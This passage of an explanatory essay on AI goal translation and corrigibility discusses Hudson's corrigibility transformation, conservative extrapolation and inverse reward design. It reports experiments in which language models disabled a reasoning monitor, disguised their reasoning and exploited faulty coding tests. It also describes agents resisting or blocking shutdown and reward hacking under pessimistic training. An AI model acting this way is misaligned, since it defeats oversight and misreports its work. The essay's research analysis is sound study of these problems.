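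Designers can reduce this problem by fixing in advance a physical channel through which answers arrive. The AI then has to recognise a signal rather than a state of mind, much as in Holtman's proposal to define rewards by sensor readings. This approach shares that proposal's weakness, because someone who shouldn't have access may send the signal. An agent with a goal of its own may also have a reason to block the channel.

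### Making an agent accept the answer

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for removing an agent's incentive to block correction. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it doesn't resist correction. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same whether or not updates sent through designated channels would take effect. Such a goal therefore gives the agent no reason to prevent or provoke those updates.

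In one of Hudson's examples, an agent trying to reach a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. The agent will refuse the requests if it can. If designers forbid refusals, it will take a detour to press the button, and if they reward it for shutting down, it will try to trigger a request.

The transformation first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then gives the agent a new goal, under which each action earns the value it would have by the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting them. For illustration, suppose the target is worth 10, the tile requests a shutdown half the time, the detour costs 1, and the bonus is 0.1:

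| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the best action is to go straight to the target and accept any shutdown request. The agent considers only the immediate reward for each choice, so it has no future reward to protect. It also receives that reward before it carries out the action, so it gains nothing by tampering with its goal afterwards.

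Hudson proved that the method produces a corrigible goal from almost any original goal, as long as the original doesn't intrinsically value which goal the agent has. Until somebody requests an update, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. This part of the result assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the goal behind it. An extended version also discourages the agent from creating other agents that resist correction, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

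Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models could pass a set of coding tests only by exploiting faults in them. A monitor read the models' reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on the tests about 92% of the time, as the original goal encouraged them to.

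That last figure shows that corrigibility does little to improve the goal itself. A corrigible hospital AI would let the doctors replace "no symptoms reported", but until they did, it would keep satisfying that goal by silencing patients. It would also accept a bad replacement as readily as a good one. Hudson acknowledges that whoever controls the update channel could switch an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests, and suggests commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may send which updates.

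The way the method works creates further problems for goal translation, which Hudson doesn't discuss. The new goal depends on each action's value under the original goal, and in an ontological crisis some of those values are undefined. The agent therefore needs a provisional translation before anyone can make it corrigible. It also has no incentive to ask for a better translation, unless its original goal gives it some other reason to ask. It values each action as if it would refuse all updates, so it counts time spent requesting one as wasted.

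Biased questions are also a problem. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing an update when it can do so at no loss to itself, and it may well lose nothing by choosing one wording over another. The agent has no motive to mislead the doctors, but also none to word its questions carefully.

### What companies tell their models to do

AI companies already give their models guidance on unclear instructions. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want, according to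 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. Under the Spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, they should try to satisfy every reading, and if they can't, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. They should also check with people who might regret a request on reflection. But the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model may point out that an angry email could be a mistake, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's second thoughts as a decision the user has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec.

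Parts of the guidance Mowshowitz describes resemble Carnap's criteria, though this comparison is an inference. Following the letter of an instruction is a kind of similarity, and following its spirit is close to fruitfulness if fruitfulness is judged by people's own purposes. But the guidance includes no way to measure either one, or to weigh them when they conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

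In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and virtue and less on rules. That presumably leaves the model more room to decide what a value term means in a new situation, so it matters more that the model shares people's concepts.

### Presenting the choice

Carnap's criteria could help people compare translations even if they can't tell an AI which one to adopt. For the hospital, the AI might present its two candidates like this:

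| What the doctors see | Organs work as before | No symptoms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: old verdicts that change | A patient with a harmless organ fault becomes "ill" | A patient with a painless tumour becomes "healthy" |
| Exactness: cases still unclear | How much loss of function counts as illness | Patients who are unable to speak |
| Fruitfulness: purposes served | Longer lives | Fewer complaints |
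| Simplicity: what the rule needs | A standard for each organ | One question per patient |
| What the AI would do differently | Treat more people who feel well | Ask fewer people how they feel |

The last row is not one of Carnap's criteria, but it may be the most useful to the doctors because it shows how each translation would change the AI's behaviour. They also learn more from examples than from scores. Similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.90 look close, even though one of the translations would ignore a tumour.

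Carnap's first step, clarifying the old concept with examples, gives the doctors some protection against a biased presentation. Before the AI shows them any translations, they could write down cases of health and illness and why they care about them. The AI would then have to explain how each translation handles cases the doctors chose. If both handle them badly, the doctors should be able to reject both and ask for others, since the AI may not have thought of the best translation yet.

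## Would it be safer to extrapolate the old goal conservatively?

The doctors may need a week to choose between two translations, and some of their questions may have no answer yet, but the hospital's AI has to act in the meantime. Under conservative extrapolation, it keeps every natural translation of its old goal and avoids actions that score badly under any of them. Armstrong recommends this for an agent whose reward has splintered, with more caution the more it has splintered. He argues that other cautious designs, such as quantilization, have a setting for how careful the agent should be but offer no good guidance on when to change that setting.

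### Choosing by the worst score

Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the candidate translations, and let Rᵢ(a) be the score that translation i gives to the expected results of action a. The agent finds the lowest score that each action gets from any translation, and picks the action whose lowest score is highest:

a* = argmaxₐ minᵢ Rᵢ(a).

Suppose the hospital's AI has two candidates and three options. The scores are invented, and doing nothing counts as zero:

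| | Sedate everyone | Treat patients | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms reported | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Organs work as before | −10 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Minimum | −10 | 35 | 0 |

Sedated patients report no symptoms, so sedation has the best average even though it damages organs. Treatment has the best minimum.

The rule handles convenient translations well. A translation that is easy to satisfy gives high scores, so it seldom sets the minimum. For example, "no symptoms reported" can't make sedation acceptable while "organs work as before" is also a candidate. If the right translation is among the candidates, the chosen action also scores at least as high under it as doing nothing does, because doing nothing has a minimum of zero and the chosen action's minimum can't be lower.

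A third candidate could be "no patient is under treatment", which fits the past fairly well because healthy people seldom need treatment. Franklin and colleagues mention a machine learning classifier that made this kind of mistake. It seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the drains that doctors insert to treat them. If the third candidate rates sedation at −30, treatment at −20 and doing nothing at 0, then doing nothing now has the best minimum, and the AI stops treating people.

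So the result depends on which candidates the designers admit. A similarity test could exclude the third candidate if the hospital's records included ill patients whom nobody had treated yet, but not if every ill patient in the records was already under treatment. The designers also need a simplicity test to keep out arbitrary exceptions, such as "but treating patients after today is terrible". If they admitted every such exception, each new action would get a terrible score from some candidate, and the minimum would give no guidance.

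When an agent chooses by the worst score across translations, similarity and simplicity only have to determine which translations it considers, not which is best. This makes a lenient similarity threshold less dangerous. Lowering the threshold only adds translations that can rule out an option, which makes the agent less useful but preserves the guarantee. If the agent instead picked the most attainable translation above the threshold, lowering the threshold would let in worse goals.

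A softer rule combines the minimum, with weight λ, and the average, with weight 1 − λ. With the first two candidates, the AI treats patients if λ is above 1/7. With all three, it treats them if λ is between 1/7 and about 0.48, and does nothing if λ is higher. With a λ of 0.3, it would treat patients in both cases. But this rule loses the guarantee, since the AI would now treat patients even though this scores −20 under one translation. For broad preferences, such as preventing slavery, Armstrong suggests a soft minimum that becomes stricter as the world moves further from the training environment.

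*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious agent as one that chooses actions whose rewards vary little across the candidates. Low variance isn't enough, because an action that scores −50 under every translation has zero variance.

### A robot that has never seen lava

Armstrong's proposal is close to one that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested on a simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treated the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, but as good evidence only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

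Their robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer, Alice, gives each type of terrain a weight. The robot assumes that she chose weights that produce good behaviour in the training world, and it works backwards to the weights she might really have wanted. The probability of a set of weights w is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of those weights before the robot sees Alice's reward, and φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training world when it follows her reward. The number β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The divisor Z(w) corrects for weights that would rate every possible design highly.

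The training world contains no lava, so the entry for lava in φ is zero, and the robot can't learn the weight of lava from Alice's reward. A terrible weight stays as likely as it was at the start. The robot samples possible weights and plans the path with the best worst case across the sample, which leads around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a training map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, then measured how often the robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. A robot that took Alice's reward literally could drive straight through the lava, whereas the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, and the cautious robot tended to go to a target that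 both sensors read as the target. A temperature agent with two thermometers could use the same rule.

In harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. The method worked about as well when Alice's reward was a formula fitted to the raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target before the robot took its uncertainty into account.

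The minimum can apply to a whole plan or to each step. Suppose a path crosses one strange square of type X and one of type Y. One candidate rates X at −10 and Y at +10, and another does the reverse. Both candidates give the whole path a total of zero, so the minimum is zero. Taking the minimum at each step gives −10 twice, for a total of −20. The stepwise rule thus scores the path lower than either candidate does, but it avoided lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they used only a limited sample of candidates. The whole-path rule needs a single candidate that gives every dangerous terrain a low rating, while the stepwise rule only needs each terrain to get a low rating from some candidate.

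They also acknowledge the obvious drawback that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. An AI would leave alone a cure unlike any in its records for the same reason. They expect that the robot would have to ask its designer about such cases. This is probably the best reply to the charge that caution would paralyze the AI, since caution then lets it wait safely for an answer.

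Waiting is safe only when inaction does no harm. In a hospital, a patient may die while the AI does nothing, and a translated goal that compares patients with their condition on admission would give that inaction a negative score. It might be better to set the zero point at whatever the hospital's staff would do without the AI.

### Scores on different scales

The choice of zero point also affects which action the rule selects. If we subtract 100 from every score that "no symptoms reported" gives, the actions keep the same order and margins under that translation, but their scores become 0 for sedation, −60 for treatment and −100 for doing nothing. The minimums across the first two candidates are then −10, −60 and −100, so the AI sedates everyone.

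Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. If every candidate gives the robot's starting position a score of zero, the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly. In a preliminary comparison, they got the best results by giving the average behaviour from training a score of zero. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and a similarity of that kind may not hold after a change of ontology.

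Even after the zero is fixed, nothing in the old goal determines the right unit. Suppose the first treatment scores 40 for symptoms and 35 for organs, and a second scores 20 and 60. The first has the better minimum, 35 against 20. If "no symptoms reported" used a unit a quarter of the size, the symptom scores would be 160 and 80, and the second treatment would have the better minimum, 60 against 35.

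This objection is weaker than it looks, because changing a unit can't turn a negative score into a positive one. The chosen action still does at least as well as doing nothing, according to every translation. The arbitrary unit affects only which of the acceptable actions the AI prefers, and it is reasonable to leave that choice to the doctors.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A veto protects only features that appear in at least one candidate. If all the candidates are about happiness, none of them will rule out replacing happy humans with happy robots. Armstrong's feature-preserving reward is meant to prevent this even if nobody anticipated robots. It penalizes situations that are improbable under the training model, using log Q(e), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to situation e.

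With logarithms to base 2, a situation with a probability of one in eight loses 3 points, and one with a probability of one in a million loses about 20. Suppose "no symptoms reported" gives 10 points to a ward of cooled patients, which has the one-in-a-million probability, and 6 to an ordinary ward, which has the one-in-eight probability. The cooled ward then totals about −10 and the ordinary ward 3.

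Armstrong's main formula multiplies the penalty by the gap between the situation's reward and the highest reward in training. He does not mention that a situation with the highest reward has no gap, so it gets no penalty however strange it is. A world of perfectly happy robots could be one such situation. Adding the penalty to the reward, as in the hospital example, avoids this flaw.

In any case, he thinks the penalty is almost certainly too restrictive. If the date is one of the model's features, every situation after training is improbable. The penalty would also apply to situations that include people who lack a feature everyone in the training data shared. A hospital where nobody was ill would be improbable, so the AI would have a reason not to cure too many patients.

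His repair is for designers to add examples that show what matters, such as humans as good cases and robots as bad ones, and to name features that are free to vary, such as the date, or pairs of features that may occur separately. For instance, they could tell a medical AI that digestion and brain activity need not occur together, and that it should protect brain activity. Patients who recovered from cancer lived longer, but they also complained about pain and paid more taxes, and designers could exclude the complaints and taxes from the goal.

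Without such instructions, a cautious AI can't distinguish important features from trivial ones. Armstrong gives the example of a self-driving taxi that learns from journeys in which every passenger survived and the car was always yellow. The taxi has no reason to give the passengers' survival more weight than the car's color. Armstrong acknowledges that each feature the designers allow to vary also creates new ways for the AI to go wrong.

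A change of ontology makes the penalty harder to apply, because Q is defined over the states of the old model. If a new state has an old counterpart, the agent can give it the counterpart's probability. A state with no counterpart has no probability under Q. If the agent treats the missing probability as zero, the penalty is infinite, and the agent will refuse any action that might lead to that state. The temperature agent might then refuse to do anything in a world made of quantum states. Designers can't exempt the relevant features from the penalty in advance, because they don't yet know what those features are.

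### Tests on games, images and language models

Before an agent can compare translations, something has to produce them. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, that built a program for this and tested it on CoinRun, the game in which trained agents ran past the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe how the program looked at 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there. It then proposed two rewards that both fitted its training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. They compared four agents on 50,000 new levels:

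| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| "Prudent": pursues both proposed rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward that a person picked from two images | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat random movement to the right. One answer from a person gave the largest improvement. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many unlabelled examples, and that the company hoped to eventually need none.

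The prudent agent maximised the average of the two rewards, so the experiment did not test worst-case choice. In CoinRun, an agent can usually collect the coin and then run to the right, so the two goals seldom conflict. Maximising the average works well in such cases, but it would lead an agent to choose sedation in the hospital. The program is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well it would work elsewhere.

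An openly described method does something similar for classifiers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which must fit all the labelled examples. They also train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because two heads could give opposite answers based on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

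In one test, every water bird in the training photographs appeared against water and every land bird against land. The researchers scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Theirs was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. On images of tumours from a new hospital, it scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best rival. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%. A rival reached 81.1%, but only when its developers could tune it using labels for each group.

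A later method keeps all the heads and changes their weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, gave 100 heads to a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. After a person labels a few examples, each head's weight is divided by about 2.7 for every example it gets wrong. On a standard benchmark, the original model scored 88.4%, an equal average of the heads scored 87.1%, and the reweighted heads scored 89.7% after ten labelled examples for each type of question. The equal average did worse than the original model because it mixed readings that were sensible on their own. Reweighting did not improve on the equal average on four other datasets, where the researchers think the data had changed in more basic ways than people's preferences.

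*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that adjust to blurred or noisy pictures without labels, by making their own predictions more confident. The researchers ran one such method five times with different random seeds. All five runs ended almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The researchers then kept several versions of the classifier, pushed them to differ during adjustment and averaged their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1% to 4% over existing methods.

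Another approach looks for training situations in which rival goals call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, so going to the corner worked almost as well as going to the cheese. They used a second program to pick mazes where the mouse had high regret, meaning that it scored much less than the best possible mouse would have. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program kept picking such mazes. The mouse then learned the right goal even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere, whereas standard training needed about 10%.

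They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must also do well in deployment, if deployment uses situations from the same space. Training on the situations with the lowest scores doesn't guarantee this, because some mazes are impossible and every mouse scores zero there. In a more complex game with keys and chests, however, one version of the regret method did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly.

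Regret could also replace the minimum in a choice between translations, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use it that way. An action's regret under a translation is how much worse it scores than the best action under that translation. With the first two hospital candidates, the largest regret is 45 for sedation, 60 for treatment and 100 for doing nothing, so the rule picks sedation. Regret doesn't depend on where each scale's zero is, and it makes paralysis less likely. But it gives up the veto, which was the reason for being conservative.

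None of these experiments involved a change of ontology, since the mouse, the robot and the classifiers met new situations through the same grids, measurements or pixels as before. Most of the methods also relied on outside information to choose among readings of the examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the mazes where the two goals differ, but an agent in an ontological crisis has no such reward. The studies do show that programs can find several readings of one set of examples, which is part of what conservative extrapolation needs.

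Developers use worst-case choice with language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on different parts of the data and gives each answer the lowest reward that any of them implies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related form of pessimism when a program generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It proves that pessimism improves the choice in a setting simpler than real language. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training at one stage increased reward hacking when the models kept learning later. An agent that keeps revising its ontology also keeps learning, so designers shouldn't assume that its early caution will last.

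### When the right translation is missing

The guarantee holds only if the right translation is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about their robot, which considers only rewards that are weighted sums of its features. If it saw each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum that rated lava badly and everything else correctly. The robot would then be choosing among wrong rewards, however cautious it was.

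Adding more candidates helps only if they differ in the right way. In the bird experiment, Lee, Yao and Finn also used a person's labels to choose between the members of the ordinary ensemble. This raised its worst-group accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because both members had learned to rely on the background. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit in models that score language models' answers. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, held up better than those whose members shared it, but some failures were still common to every member. The paper also cites work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between members was only weakly related to error. An AI that becomes careful only when its translations disagree may therefore not notice when all of them are wrong.

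This weakness matters most if the agent can influence the list. Under worst-case choice, the agent can gain a lot by dropping a strict translation but nothing by adding an easy one. If "organs work as before" is missing from the hospital's list, for example, sedation becomes the best action. A designer should therefore check the translations the agent has rejected at least as carefully as those it has kept. The feature-preserving penalty gives some protection, because it would count against a ward full of sedated patients whichever translations were missing.

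### Extrapolating people's wishes instead

Value extrapolation starts from a goal that somebody has already stated or taught, and Franklin and colleagues want the new version to keep as much of the old meaning as possible. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes largely agreed.

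Given Homer's instruction to increase honour, a conservative AI would keep reputation, good conduct and revenge as candidate meanings, and would avoid anything that reduced one of them. It might find little to do, because forgiving an enemy reduces revenge and killing him may violate good conduct. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out whether Homer and everyone else would still want revenge if they were wiser and better informed. If they wouldn't, it could drop revenge from the goal, even though a faithful translation of "honour" would have to keep it.

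Coherent extrapolated volition could therefore correct a bad goal, and it would matter less if the stated goal's terms had no counterpart in the new ontology. But it is harder to check, because nobody has a record of what people would want if they were wiser. By contrast, the hospital's doctors can compare a translation of "healthy" with thousands of old cases. Coherent extrapolated volition also leaves part of the translation problem unsolved, because the AI would still have to find people and their wishes in its own ontology.
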